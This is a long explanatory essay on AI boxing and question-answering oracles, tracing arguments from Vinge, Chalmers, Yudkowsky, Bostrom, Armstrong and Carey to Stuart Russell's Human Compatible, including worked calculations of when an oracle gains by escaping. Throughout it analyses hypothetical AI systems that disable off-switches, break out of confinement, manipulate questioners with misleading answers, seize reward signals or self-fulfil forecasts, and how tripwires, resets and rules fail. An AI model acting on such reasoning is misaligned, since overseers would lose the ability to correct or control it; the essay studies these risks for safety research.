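# "Can't we just put it in a box?": Stuart Russell on why confining an AI does not fix its objective

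## Confined machines and question-answering oracles before 2019

AI confinement, or boxing, means running a powerful AI system inside hardware, software and rules that limit what it can receive, send or touch. An oracle is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. Both are meant to address the worry that people may have no way to stop a superintelligence, a machine that far exceeds them at nearly every intellectual task, once it can act freely. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell treated the box as one of several easy fixes that occur to people soon after they grasp the problem. By then, others had been arguing about boxes for more than twenty-five years.

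Much of that argument mixes three separate questions: whether the machine would have any reason to affect the world outside its box, whether it could, and whether the people in charge would keep it confined, given what they might gain by letting it out.

### Objectives, agents and the coffee robot

An agent here means an AI that chooses its own actions in the world to pursue an objective, which is whatever its choices are scored by. Saying that a machine "wants" something is shorthand for the thing raising its score. Russell's example is a self-driving taxi whose goal is to reach the airport, and which turns camera images into signals to the wheel and brakes twenty times a second.

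Russell calls the usual way of building such systems the standard model. People write down an objective, give it to the machine and let the machine optimise it. The objective is fixed if the machine treats it as complete and certain, so that nothing people later say or do can revise it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw the drawback in 1960, after watching a checkers program learn to play far better than its author. He wrote that if we cannot interfere effectively with a machine once it is running, we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

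A fixed objective also gives a machine other goals. Russell imagines a robot whose only objective is to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it is dead, so a sufficiently intelligent robot has a reason to disable its off-switch, even if nobody has built in a survival instinct. Suppose the robot scores 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 otherwise, and always succeeds unless somebody turns it off on the way, which has a one in ten chance of happening. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch first, provided that disabling it doesn't reduce its chance of success. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, meaning one worth pursuing because it helps with the objective. Russell also counts acquiring money, computing power and knowledge as instrumental goals.

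The calculation applies only to a machine that can represent the switch and has some way to reach it. Boxing the machine is meant to remove its access to the switch without changing its objective.

### Could a mind talk its way out?

In the classic statement of the problem, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler later suggested an approach that didn't require the machine to be docile. People would surround it with rules or physical barriers, examine its results, and use the ones that looked safe.

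The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called this confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He compared the machine to a person shut in a house, with a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner, given some years of their own time, could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. At that ratio, a year of thought inside the house takes about half a minute outside, and a single night outside gives the prisoner more than a thousand years to think.

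Vinge concluded more from this story than it supports. A prisoner with plenty of time to think but almost no information about the keepers may run out of things to think about. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. The slow keepers can also take as long as they like to consider a piece of advice before acting on it. The story also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave, as anyone shut in a house would, but a machine might not.

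Vinge's reply to Drexler's other safeguard, rules for the machine, has held up better. He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competition between people would then favour the dangerous version. This objection is about the people who control the machine, so no improvement in confinement would answer it.

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers analyzed the strictest box anyone had proposed, which he called the "leakproof" singularity. Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world whose laws let nothing out, watch its behavior, and then decide whether to give it access to our world. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof version is impossible, or at least pointless, because the system is useful only if somebody observes it, and observing it lets information into our world, where it has effects. A system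 that can talk to its observers can describe the diseases it would cure if they released it. Even a system that cannot talk can, if it has read human texts, model human psychology and behave in whatever way will get it released. The developers would therefore have to stop information from leaking in as well, including through quirks in the simulated world's design that might reveal something about its designers.

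Chalmers thought confinement almost certainly hopeless against a system far beyond human ability, but quite reasonable for the early stages and almost certainly safer than giving the first such systems bodies. His pessimism was also conditional, in that he thought the system would almost certainly escape if it wanted to.

### Does an oracle need goals?

One hope was that an oracle would need no goals, because it only answers questions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, wrote in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008) that people who reinvent the oracle usually begin with this claim. He replied that a machine needs goals to decide how to think. It has to choose which knowledge to acquire, which features of its data matter, and which of all possible replies to give. Good answers are a tiny fraction of the possible outputs, so some process has to steer strongly towards them.

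People overlook this, he suggested, because they don't notice their own steering. When somebody asks you the time and you glance at your watch and say half past seven, it doesn't feel as though you wanted anything. But your reply depended on a brain shaped to answer, a watch you worked to pay for, and the skill of turning your head, which you learned as an infant.

Strong steering toward a slightly wrong target can produce grotesque results. Yudkowsky's example is a machine rewarded for answering quickly that fills the universe with "tiny users asking tiny questions" and gives them fast answers that use few resources. He also doubted that a prohibition would fix the design. If the builders assign an infinite penalty to any effect on the world other than through answers, every course of action incurs it, because merely running the machine moves electrons and spins a disk, which disturbs the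 surroundings very slightly. The rule then no longer ranks one action above another. He saw a weakness in confinement too, because the people outside are not secure systems and their vulnerabilities do not get patched. He had tested this in games where one person played the AI and tried to persuade another to release it.

Yudkowsky claimed that getting an oracle to answer questions in the way its programmers meant, and to do nothing else, is about as hard as the general problem of giving a machine good goals. He did not claim that building one was impossible. His argument has a gap, however. A pocket calculator also selects one of a tiny number of correct outputs from many possible ones, and it has no preferences about anything beyond its display. Selecting good answers requires optimisation, but the claim that this optimisation must range over the state of the world, including users, is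 a further step. That step seems plausible for the machine Yudkowsky had in mind, which plans its own inquiries and rewrites its own code, but it is much less obvious for other designs.

### *Thinking Inside the Box*

The only analysis of oracles that Russell cites in *Human Compatible* is *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They chose oracles because the general problem of controlling a superintelligence had proved harder than expected. A machine that acts on the world only by answering questions looked easier to control, but this case was difficult too. The controls they consider include physical restrictions on the machine and rules or rewards that shape its motivation.

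Physical confinement is meant to stop a machine from acting directly on the world. The machine has no network connection or manipulators. It takes in questions, consults read-only data, and displays text. The great advantage of this approach is that it does not depend on the machine's objective. Confinement fails if the builders overlooked a physical channel, and it does nothing about the channel they left open on purpose, which is the text that people read.

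Keepers can narrow that channel, for example by allowing the oracle to answer only yes or no. Each answer then transmits at most one bit, which leaves little room for persuasion, but twenty answers are enough to pick out one message from about a million. Even a single wrong answer can do serious harm if the question was whether a new vaccine is safe. Narrower output is also harder to check, since a bare "yes" comes without reasons.

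Keepers may instead limit what the machine knows. They can withhold facts about its operators, or restore it to an earlier state after every answer so that it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to the next. But useful questions still reveal information, and a very capable system may infer much from little. Somebody who asks about the cause of a disease, for example, reveals a good deal about the bodies, worries and scientific level of the people asking. Resetting the machine also discards whatever it had worked out, which makes it less useful.

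Another precaution is to ask several oracles the same question and distrust any answer on which they differ. This catches independent errors but works poorly against errors the oracles share. Oracles with the same objective may all give the same misleading answer, even without communicating, because that answer best serves the objective.

Controls on motivation try to remove the machine's reason for misbehaving. The simplest are written rules, such as an instruction to stay in the box or to leave the world alone. These run into the difficulty Yudkowsky had described, that people understand the phrase "affecting the world" but nobody knows how to define it for a machine. Rules about definite quantities, such as a deadline or a region of space, are easier to state but cover less, because an answer the machine gives before the deadline can still have effects long after it.

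Rewards avoid the need for a definition: the keepers pay the machine, in score, for answers they judge to be good. But then the machine's objective concerns the keepers' judgement, and there are two ways to improve that without improving the answers. One is to give replies that merely look right, which is easiest on exactly the questions people cannot check for themselves. The other is to take over the mechanism that delivers the reward. (Armstrong later worked on a design that scores an oracle only on occasions when nobody reads its answer.)

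Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer in general than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. This modest conclusion is fair, because they were reasoning about machines that did not exist and had no failure rates to go on. Listing the ways each control can fail also does not show that all of them would fail together, so combining controls should help. The benefit is limited because several controls share a weak point, the person who reads the oracle's answer and acts on it. Even an honest oracle gives that person advice of superhuman quality, and Yudkowsky took little comfort in the idea of humans wielding powers they could not have invented.

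### What a system can do and what it wants

Two years later Bostrom introduced terms that the field still mostly uses. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he separated capability control, which limits what an AI can do, from motivation selection, which shapes what it wants to do. *Superintelligence 13*, one of a series of reading-group guides to the book, describes the main kinds of capability control, including boxing. Stunting limits the system's abilities or its information. Tripwires are tests, run without the system's knowledge, that shut it down if it breaks a set limit, and its keepers may leave out bait to tempt it. Bostrom also counted incentives as capability control, since they leave the system's goals alone and arrange its surroundings so that cooperating serves those goals. For instance, future rewards might be discounted so heavily that no long-term plot is worth the risk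 of detection.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Motivation selection method* lists Bostrom's four kinds of motivation selection. Direct specification means writing out the goals or rules. Domesticity means giving the system modest ambitions of limited scope. Indirect normativity means specifying a procedure for working out the right values instead of the values themselves. Augmentation means starting with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and making it more capable.

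An oracle may be a confined agent with ambitions of its own or a system with no ambitions beyond the answer, which explains some of the earlier confusion. The two look identical from outside as long as the confinement holds. According to *Superintelligence 15*, the guide to Bostrom's next chapter, an oracle could be a tool that is not much like an agent, or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. The guide also says that anyone who can make a good oracle can probably make a generally capable AI. The restriction would then last only as long as the builders chose to keep it.

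Not everyone accepted that capability control was so fragile. The science writer Brian Clegg, reviewing the book, thought Bostrom had paid too little attention to ways of cutting the power by hand, if necessary at the power station. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, expected engineers to keep reprogramming systems whose decisions they disliked, as they always had. Both described what people can do to a machine that they know is misbehaving and that has not prepared for them. Bostrom worried about a machine whose misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that has prepared for human intervention. In remarks that appear in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he allowed that limits could be useful early in development, but did not expect a superintelligence to stay confined "forever, or even for a short time". The guide to his chapter on control compares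 these methods to slowing down AI research, because they give people time to find a better solution but someone less careful may build an unconfined system in the meantime. The guide also raises the possibility that this view is too gloomy, since a well-managed confined system might be nearly as useful as an unconfined one with good goals.

A deliberate escape requires both an attempt and a failure of the box. If *p* is the chance that the system tries to get out, and *q* the chance that the box fails when it does, the chance of escape is *p* × *q*. A box that fails one time in a hundred makes escape a hundred times less likely than it would be with no box, so strengthening the box seems sensible as long as *q* stays low. Vinge, Chalmers and Bostrom all expected *q* to rise as the machine grew more capable. For a sufficiently capable machine, nearly all the protection would have to come from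 a low *p*, which depends on the objective. The product also leaves out any harm that a system does through its answers without escaping. Bostrom's two kinds of control therefore left Russell with the question of whether limiting what a machine can do makes its objective matter less.

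## Russell's argument in 2019: why a sealed system would still reach outside

Russell's answer takes up about two pages of *Human Compatible*, in the chapter *The Not-So-Great AI Debate*. It comes just after he rejects the off-switch (pages 160 to 161), because a superintelligent machine would foresee that people might use it and take steps to stop them.

### The oracle and its difficulties

Russell imagines a strict oracle (page 161) that can be as intelligent as anyone likes but answers each question only with yes, no or a probability. It can consult everything people know through a read-only connection, but it has no direct access to the internet. He admits that people would have to do without superintelligent robots and assistants. They could still ask whether an infectious organism causes Alzheimer's disease, or whether banning autonomous weapons is a good idea, and he thinks trustworthy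 answers would be enormously valuable.

The limit on output is looser than it looks, because a probability given to six decimal places carries about as much information as twenty yes-or-no answers. Operators would have to round it to keep the channel narrow.

Russell then raises three difficulties (page 162). First, an oracle will study the computers it runs on and the mysterious beings who stocked its library and ask it questions. It will do so at least as diligently as people study physics and their own origins. Second, if its objective is to give accurate answers in a reasonable time, it would do better with more computing power and with questioners who asked only simple questions, so it has an incentive to break out and get both. Third, nobody has yet invented a firewall that is secure against ordinary humans, let alone a superintelligence.

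Little of this was new. Chalmers had discussed what a confined system might infer about its makers, and Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had listed ways that confinement can fail. The incentive to obtain easy questions is a less extreme version of Yudkowsky's universe of tiny users. Russell added a direct link to the coffee robot. An objective as harmless as answering correctly and promptly gives a machine a reason to leave its box, just as fetching coffee gives it a reason to disable its off switch.

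An oracle may be able to control its questioners without breaching the firewall. Suppose researchers ask it whether a difficult field is worth pursuing, and it answers no. If nobody checks that answer for years, the oracle avoids many hard questions.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose an oracle scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It is right 70% of the time inside its box, and would be right 95% of the time with computing power from outside. If it tries to break out and fails, its keepers shut it down and it scores 0. Let *q* be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The oracle's expected score is then 0.95 × *q* if it tries to break out and 0.70 if it stays put.

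Trying is worth 0.855 if attempts succeed 90% of the time, but only 0.57 if they succeed 60% of the time, compared with 0.70 for staying put. Trying is therefore the better choice when the success rate is above about 74%, which is 0.70 divided by 0.95.

A good box can therefore deter attempts as well as defeat them, a point in its favour that Russell does not mention. Multiplying the chance of an attempt by the chance that the box fails, as if the two were independent, understates the benefit of confinement, because the oracle here stops trying once *q* drops below 74%. But the box changes only the odds of success, and the oracle would still do better on its objective with the outside computing power. It will therefore try as soon as it estimates, rightly or wrongly, that its chances are good enough.

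The threshold also depends on what the oracle loses if it fails. Suppose it expects a hundred questions, a breakout would help with all of them, and a failed attempt loses it only the current question because its keepers find it too valuable to shut down. Staying put is worth 70. A single attempt is worth 95 if it succeeds and 69.3 if it fails. With keepers this lenient, an attempt is worthwhile whenever its chance of success exceeds about 3%, so even a very good box would not deter the oracle.

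Changing what the score depends on could remove the oracle's reason to reach outside the box, however weak the box was. If outside computing power made the oracle no more accurate, an attempt would be worth 0.70 × *q*, which can never exceed the 0.70 it gets by staying inside.

### What the argument assumes

Such an incentive leads the oracle to try to reach outside the box only if its score depends on something there, such as hardware or the choice of questions, and it chooses its actions by predicting how they will affect those things. It also needs enough knowledge of the outside to make these predictions, and a channel through which to act.

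Russell's design supplies most of what the argument needs. The library provides the knowledge, the oracle's answers reach the outside world even if the firewall holds, and faster hardware would raise its score because it is scored on speed. He says least about whether the oracle considers its effects on the world when it plans, and the argument is easiest to dispute on that point.

Readers discussed this gap in the comments on *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"*, a review of the book by a researcher who had spent two summers at Russell's centre. One contrasted a program that finds and takes the action that would produce the most paperclips with a program that finds the same action but only prints a description of it. The second program plans about paperclips, but nothing in its design aims at getting anyone to follow the plan. Another reader replied that this difference may be hard to preserve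 in training. If people train the whole system on its results, they may get one that prints the best plan, or one that maximises the chance that its operator believes it has done so. The latter plans over its effects on a person, but at first it may look the same as the former.

### Sound calculators and the choice of what to compute

Russell thinks some of these problems may be solvable, particularly if people restrict oracles to "provably sound logical or Bayesian calculators" (page 162). A logical calculator deduces conclusions from premises, and a Bayesian one revises probabilities based on evidence. Either is sound if it can output only what its information warrants, and people could check mathematically that the algorithm meets this condition. A sound oracle could not give a misleading "no" for its effect on the questioner unless its information supported that answer.

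*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) had already described a narrow oracle for mathematics. Computer algebra systems, which solve equations and compute integrals, are useful but have known design flaws. Theorem provers check every step of an argument from stated axioms. Joining the two would give an oracle whose answers come with a guarantee. Sarma and Hay left out general question-answering systems because their designs vary too much for rigorous analysis.

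Mathematics is also the easiest case, because it defines exactly when one statement follows from another. The answer about Alzheimer's disease depends on published studies, some of which are wrong, and a sound calculator guarantees only that its answer follows from the information it was given.

Russell's own reservation concerns the process that decides which computations to run. A sound calculator needs such a process because it could otherwise derive true statements forever without reaching the one somebody asked about. The process has an incentive to reach strong conclusions quickly, and therefore to acquire computing resources and preserve its own existence.

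Russell had worked on this choice since the 1980s. Researchers call it metareasoning, which *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes as solving the problem of how to solve a problem. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, treat it as a decision problem in its own right. A program has several options and does not know which is best. Each computation costs *c* and reveals something about the options. After *N* computations the program stops and takes the option that looks best, so its expected score is

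expected value of the chosen option − *c* × expected *N*.

The program should continue only while further computation is likely to improve its choice by more than *c*, the amount each computation subtracts from its score. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy's average number of computations cannot exceed the value of perfect information divided by *c*. The value of perfect information is how much better the program would do, on average, if it knew which option was best. If that value is 0.3 and *c* is 0.01, the program runs at most 30 computations on average. If *c* falls to 0.001, the limit rises to 300. Lowering *c* never leaves the program worse off, which is a mathematical form of the incentive Russell describes. But even if *c* were zero, computation could not improve the average score by more than 0.3.

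In this model, the program can only run another computation or stop, and neither choice changes *c*. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explicitly assumes that computations have no external effects. A process limited to those choices would score higher on a faster machine but could not get one. The incentive Russell worries about therefore matters only if the process can also represent its hardware and act on it.

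Some current systems have lost that separation. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) notes that when agents operate software through its graphical interface, a tool may both return information and carry out actions. Such an agent partly decides what to do when it decides what to find out. A sound calculator without tools would be better off, because its designers could focus on one component and keep its list of options short. Russell does not consider whether a short list would be enough.

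### AlphaGo++ and the Go board

Two chapters after *The Not-So-Great AI Debate*, Russell returns to the oracle with a story about AlphaGo, which has far less information than an oracle would have (pages 206 to 208). AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017, trained by playing a near-copy of itself for a reward of +1 per win. Its world is a board of 361 points, each empty or holding a black or white stone. It has no information about the computer it runs on, the code that decides who has won, or the identity of its opponent. Its opponent improves as it does, so it keeps winning about half its games.

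Russell imagines AlphaGo++, a much more intelligent version of AlphaGo that would not accept that the world is just a Go board, because that leaves too much unexplained, including where the opponent's moves come from and what physics carries out its decisions. Through experiments, it works out how its computer and code operate and infers that other beings must exist. It tries out patterns of stones to see whether these beings can read them, builds up a language, and persuades them to reprogram its reward so that it always receives +1. Researchers call this kind of short-circuit wireheading. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats pressed a lever wired to their brains until they collapsed.

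Russell says that AlphaGo++ would learn about the wider universe just as the oracle would. The board can carry enough information for this, since a single position can encode several hundred bits. The weak step in his argument is that AlphaGo++ could infer facts about its keepers from the board. Moves in a simulated game look the same on any computer that runs the simulation correctly, so they carry very little evidence about the hardware and even less about the people who own it. Greater intelligence cannot make up for missing evidence, which was also a problem for Vinge's fast-thinking prisoner. An oracle with a library of human knowledge does not have this problem, so it is a better example for Russell's purpose than AlphaGo++.

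Russell considers the problem more serious when people supply the reward by judging how a machine behaves, a case Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had raised for oracles. He expects a capable enough machine to work out how to control those people.

He also warns against taking such stories too literally (pages 209 to 210). Even the real AlphaGo does not always act as if its purpose were to win. When it calculates that its opponent has a winning strategy, it plays more or less at random instead of setting traps, because it assumes the opponent will make no mistakes. Russell concludes that arguments that begin "suppose that robot R has purpose P", as his oracle argument does, can build intuition but cannot yield theorems about real machines.

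### The objection that nobody builds in such drives

Two well-known sceptics thought this reasoning misplaced. Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, said that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in, and saw no reason why they would. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, accused those who predict an AI takeover of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. The introduction to his later essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* quotes his explanation that human despots are products of natural selection in one species of primate, and that nothing about intelligence makes them inevitable.

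Russell replies that the machine will acquire these drives as instrumental goals, whether or not anyone builds them in (pages 165 to 166). In the breakout example, the gap between 70% and 95% was reason enough for the oracle to escape, though nobody had given it a wish for freedom. Leaving out objectives altogether does not help either, because a machine for which all actions are equally good might as well be a random number generator.

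In the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), Pinker said he and Russell probably agreed that intelligence does not by definition come with particular goals. They disagree about what happens once a machine has been given a goal.

LeCun argued that point with Russell on Facebook in 2019, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Russell described a simple mathematical model of the coffee robot and added a button that switches off the human who might switch off the robot. He said the robot's best policy is to press the button, even without hatred or a survival instinct. Tony Zador, LeCun's co-author on an article about AI risk, questioned whether this was the best policy, since people might retaliate. Russell answered that it was the best policy in the model as he had defined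 it.

Russell and Zador were both right. In Russell's model, pressing the button has no downside, while Zador insisted that in reality the downside would be large. Similarly, in the breakout example, the machine always has an incentive to break out, but trying is worthwhile only above some chance of success. Russell had proved that the incentive can arise without any built-in drive, but not that a real machine would find it worth acting on.

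LeCun's main reply was that engineers would have to be very foolish to omit safeguards. He expected them to add protective terms to the objective, and a mechanism for adding more as problems emerged, just as carmakers fit brakes. He pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks years before. Russell took this as evidence for his own view, since a company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He also doubted that protective terms could be free of loopholes. The update mechanism is the stronger part of LeCun's answer, because an objective that people can revise is no longer fixed in Russell's sense. But the mechanism works only if the machine has no reason to prevent the revision. A machine that expects to score worse on its present objective after a revision has the same reason to resist it as the coffee robot has to disable its off switch.

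Russell also argued that people did not need to know how future systems would work to see the danger of keeping the standard model as machines became more capable. LeCun answered that essentially no AI system of the time was autonomous. He said engineers trained a system to optimise an objective, but the system then carried out its task without regard to that objective. This challenges the premise that the machine considers its effects when it plans, at least for the systems of 2019. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, suggested that the two sides differed partly over how much risk was acceptable. LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing badly chosen objectives, he suggested, while Russell was not, because human survival was at stake.

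### Build the oracle first

Russell ends the passage on boxes by recommending one kind of box, an oracle. In 2018 his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley held a workshop and asked participants what they would do if they knew for certain that superintelligence would arrive within a decade. Russell answered that he would persuade developers to hold off on general-purpose agents and build an oracle instead (pages 162 to 163). Meanwhile, researchers would work on making oracles provably safe, as far as possible.

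He gave two reasons why this might work. A superintelligent oracle would still be worth trillions of dollars, so developers might accept the restriction. Controlling an oracle is also "almost certainly easier" than controlling a general-purpose agent, which improves the chance of solving the problem in time. His own analysis supports the second reason well, since an oracle has fewer channels and people could check its reasoning for soundness. The first reason is a guess about how companies behave, and it is open to Vinge's old objection that competition favours the less restricted machine. An oracle's value also gives developers a reason to keep running it after it misbehaves.

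The passage is more favorable to oracles than summaries of it usually suggest. SuperSummary's *Plot Summary* reduces it to the claim that the machine has every incentive to escape. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), the blogger Scott Alexander says Russell's answer is a plain no, because a smart enough machine could probably affect the world anyway. Neither mentions the workshop. Russell's magazine version of the chapter, *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, did not correct this impression, since it kept his replies to LeCun and Pinker but left out the discussion of putting an AI in a box.

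Alexander adds his own objection that if nearly everyone uses AI for everything from driving to curating social media, keeping it all in boxes is no more plausible than boxing electricity. That is a good argument against permanently confining all AI, but Russell proposed only that the developers closest to superintelligence build an oracle first, giving researchers time to make it safe.

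## Designs that change the objective, 2017 to 2020

Russell recommended an oracle as a way to gain time for a better solution. By 2019 researchers had proposed two kinds of solution, both of which change what the machine gains by reaching outside its box. Russell proposed a machine that is unsure what people want and so has a reason to let them correct it. Other researchers kept the oracle but designed its scoring so that it had nothing to gain from the outside world.

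### The loophole principle

The most direct way to stop the coffee robot from disabling its off switch is to forbid it. At a conference in 2017, the logician Moshe Vardi raised roughly this idea, that the robot be told to fetch the coffee without disabling the switch. In *Human Compatible* (pages 202 to 203), Russell replies that the robot could obey and still surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas, or zap anyone who came near. He calls the general problem the loophole principle. If a sufficiently intelligent machine has an incentive to bring something about, people generally cannot write prohibitions that stop it from doing that or something equivalent. He compares the task to writing tax law without loopholes, which people have tried and failed to do for thousands of years.

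A box is largely a set of prohibitions, and forbidding one action does not remove the incentive to find another with the same effect. Suppose the keepers forbid Russell's oracle to use a network. It would still score higher with outside computing power, so it would have an incentive to give an answer that persuades an operator to plug in a cable. If the keepers then forbid requests for cables, the oracle might recommend moving the project to a larger data centre.

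Russell supports the principle by analogy, without proving it, and does not say how intelligent a "sufficiently intelligent" machine is. Rules with loopholes can also still be useful, since tax law has them and raises a great deal of money. The principle applies better to rules than to hardware, because a machine without a network card cannot get online by finding a loophole in a rule. But even with such hardware limits, an oracle can still influence people through its answers.

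### The off-switch game

Russell proposes a machine with an incentive to defer to people, rather than one with a better fixed objective. The machine's aim is always to satisfy human preferences, but it starts out uncertain what they are and keeps revising its estimate, using people's choices as evidence. Russell calls this arrangement an assistance game, and its older name is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL).

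Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, analysed the simplest case. Russell's version in *Human Compatible* (pages 196 to 200) has a robot, Robbie, that can book a hotel for its owner, Harriet. Robbie does not know how much she would like the hotel at that price, and considers every value from −40 to +60 equally likely. Booking it at once is worth 10 on average, and dropping the plan is worth 0. Robbie can also explain the plan and wait, leaving Harriet free to switch it off. There is a 40% chance that she dislikes the hotel and does so. Otherwise she lets Robbie go ahead, and the hotels she accepts are worth 30 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

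0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18.

This beats booking at once by 8 points because Harriet prevents bad bookings, which would come up 40% of the time and lose her 20 points on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human decides rationally, waiting is never the worse choice, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad. A robot that is certain the hotel is worth exactly 10 gains nothing by waiting, because waiting is worth 10 too. If there is any chance that Harriet will refuse by mistake, that robot does better to bypass her.

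Uncertainty leads Robbie to defer only if he can also learn something from Harriet's choice. If lightning, rather than Harriet, had an even chance of switching Robbie off, waiting would be worth 5, half the value of booking at once, and Robbie would do better to disable the switch. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalised earlier results on resistance to shutdown, using machines that are uncertain about the state of the world but simply maximise expected reward.

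Harriet may also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, regardless of the hotel's value, waiting is worth 18 − 26*e*, so Robbie should defer only if she errs less than about 31% of the time. Russell accepts this, and points out that a self-driving car should not let a two-year-old passenger switch it off on the freeway. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

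An oracle built this way would ask for more computing power instead of breaking out to get it. If people refused, it would have evidence that they did not want it to have that power, and so a reason to do without it. But this works only if the oracle also trusts its keepers' judgement, and a superintelligence might conclude, perhaps correctly, that they misjudge complicated plans too often to be worth consulting.

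### Reward signals as evidence

Russell treats reward in the same way (page 208). AlphaGo++ had a reason to take over its reward signal because it was maximising that signal. In an assistance game, the signal is only evidence about the actual reward, which is how well things are going by people's own preferences. An oracle designed this way would gain nothing by taking control of its keepers' ratings, and it would lose its evidence about whether its answers had helped. This protection depends on the machine being roughly right about how ratings relate to preferences.

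### Machines that are certain and wrong

Russell himself describes the main limit of his approach (page 201). Suppose Harriet values a paperclip at 12 cents and a staple at 88 cents, but Robbie has ruled out any value below 25 cents for a paperclip. Robbie offers her four paperclips for one staple. She refuses because she would be giving up 88 cents for 48. Robbie believes the four paperclips are worth at least a dollar to her and the staple at most 75 cents, so it decides she has made a mistake. Her mistake would be smallest if a paperclip were worth 25 cents, so Robbie becomes more confident of that figure with every refusal, until it is certain and stops deferring to her.

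His solution is never to rule out a preference that is logically possible. This is manageable when the preferences concern only the price of paperclips, but people care about an unlimited number of things. Russell's example is a robot that manages the climate and has never considered that people might care about the colour of the sky. It would turn the sky orange if that slightly improved rainfall and sea level. He knew of no working system that could discover such missing concerns for itself.

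*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a robot with a mistake in its code. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, depending on a fact about human preferences that only the human knows. The two values are equally likely. In one case in ten, a programmer has got a sign wrong, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both are above 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it. This loses 50 points in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, which is more than people can gain in the other 95%. An off switch that the robot may ignore does not help, because the faulty robot expects to score more by ignoring it.

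This robot is uncertain about human preferences, as Russell recommends, but completely certain about the formula that turns preferences into scores. The example doesn't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the formula is correct. But people need an off switch most when the designers have made a mistake, so Carey wanted one that works even if other parts of the machine are wrong. Forcing the robot to obey shutdown orders raises the average score in the example to 0.9, provided that the robot cannot avoid situations where people can give them. Carey recommended adding a small module that watches for shutdown commands and is simple enough to verify, in a machine that has no incentive to remove it. Like a box, the module would offer some protection even if the objective was wrong.

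Russell does not cite Carey in the notes to his chapter. His advice to rule nothing out comes closest to a reply, but Carey had already argued that no machine can reason over every possible world and every possible set of values. Real systems would have to use approximations, and any of these could contain the error. In 2017, Smitha Milli, Russell and two colleagues proposed a more practical check, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if it has failed to predict people's orders. Carey answered that a robot that confuses two actions could predict every order and still do the wrong thing.

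Later surveys left the dispute open. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) mentions a debate over whether it is a feature or a bug that such machines may overrule people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) attributes the problem Carey found to uncertainty that the designers have not specified properly. That is a fair description, but it also shows how heavily the approach relies on designers to specify the uncertainty correctly.

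### Forecasts that make themselves true

Stuart Armstrong, who had co-written *Thinking Inside the Box*, worked on a different solution. He left the oracle with a fixed objective and looked for a way to stop its score from depending on what people did with its answers. Without such a change, an oracle could do harm even if it stayed in its box and all its forecasts were accurate.

Suppose, for example, that a bank has a 20% chance of failing this month, and its customers trust an oracle that forecasts the risk. The keepers count failure as 1 and survival as 0, and penalise the oracle by the square of the gap between its forecast and the result. If it publishes 20% and nobody reacts, its expected error is

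0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16.

If it publishes 95%, customers rush to withdraw their money, and the bank really does have a 95% chance of failing. The expected error is now

0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475.

The oracle therefore scores better by causing a run on the bank. Squared error is a proper scoring rule, meaning forecasters do best by reporting the true probability, as long as the forecast does not change that probability. An oracle that can change it has an incentive to make the world more predictable.

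Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which earns a score only on rare, randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its forecast. On those occasions, an automatic system stores the forecast, waits for the outcome and scores it. The rest of the time, the keepers give the oracle a score of zero and shut it down before they read the forecast.

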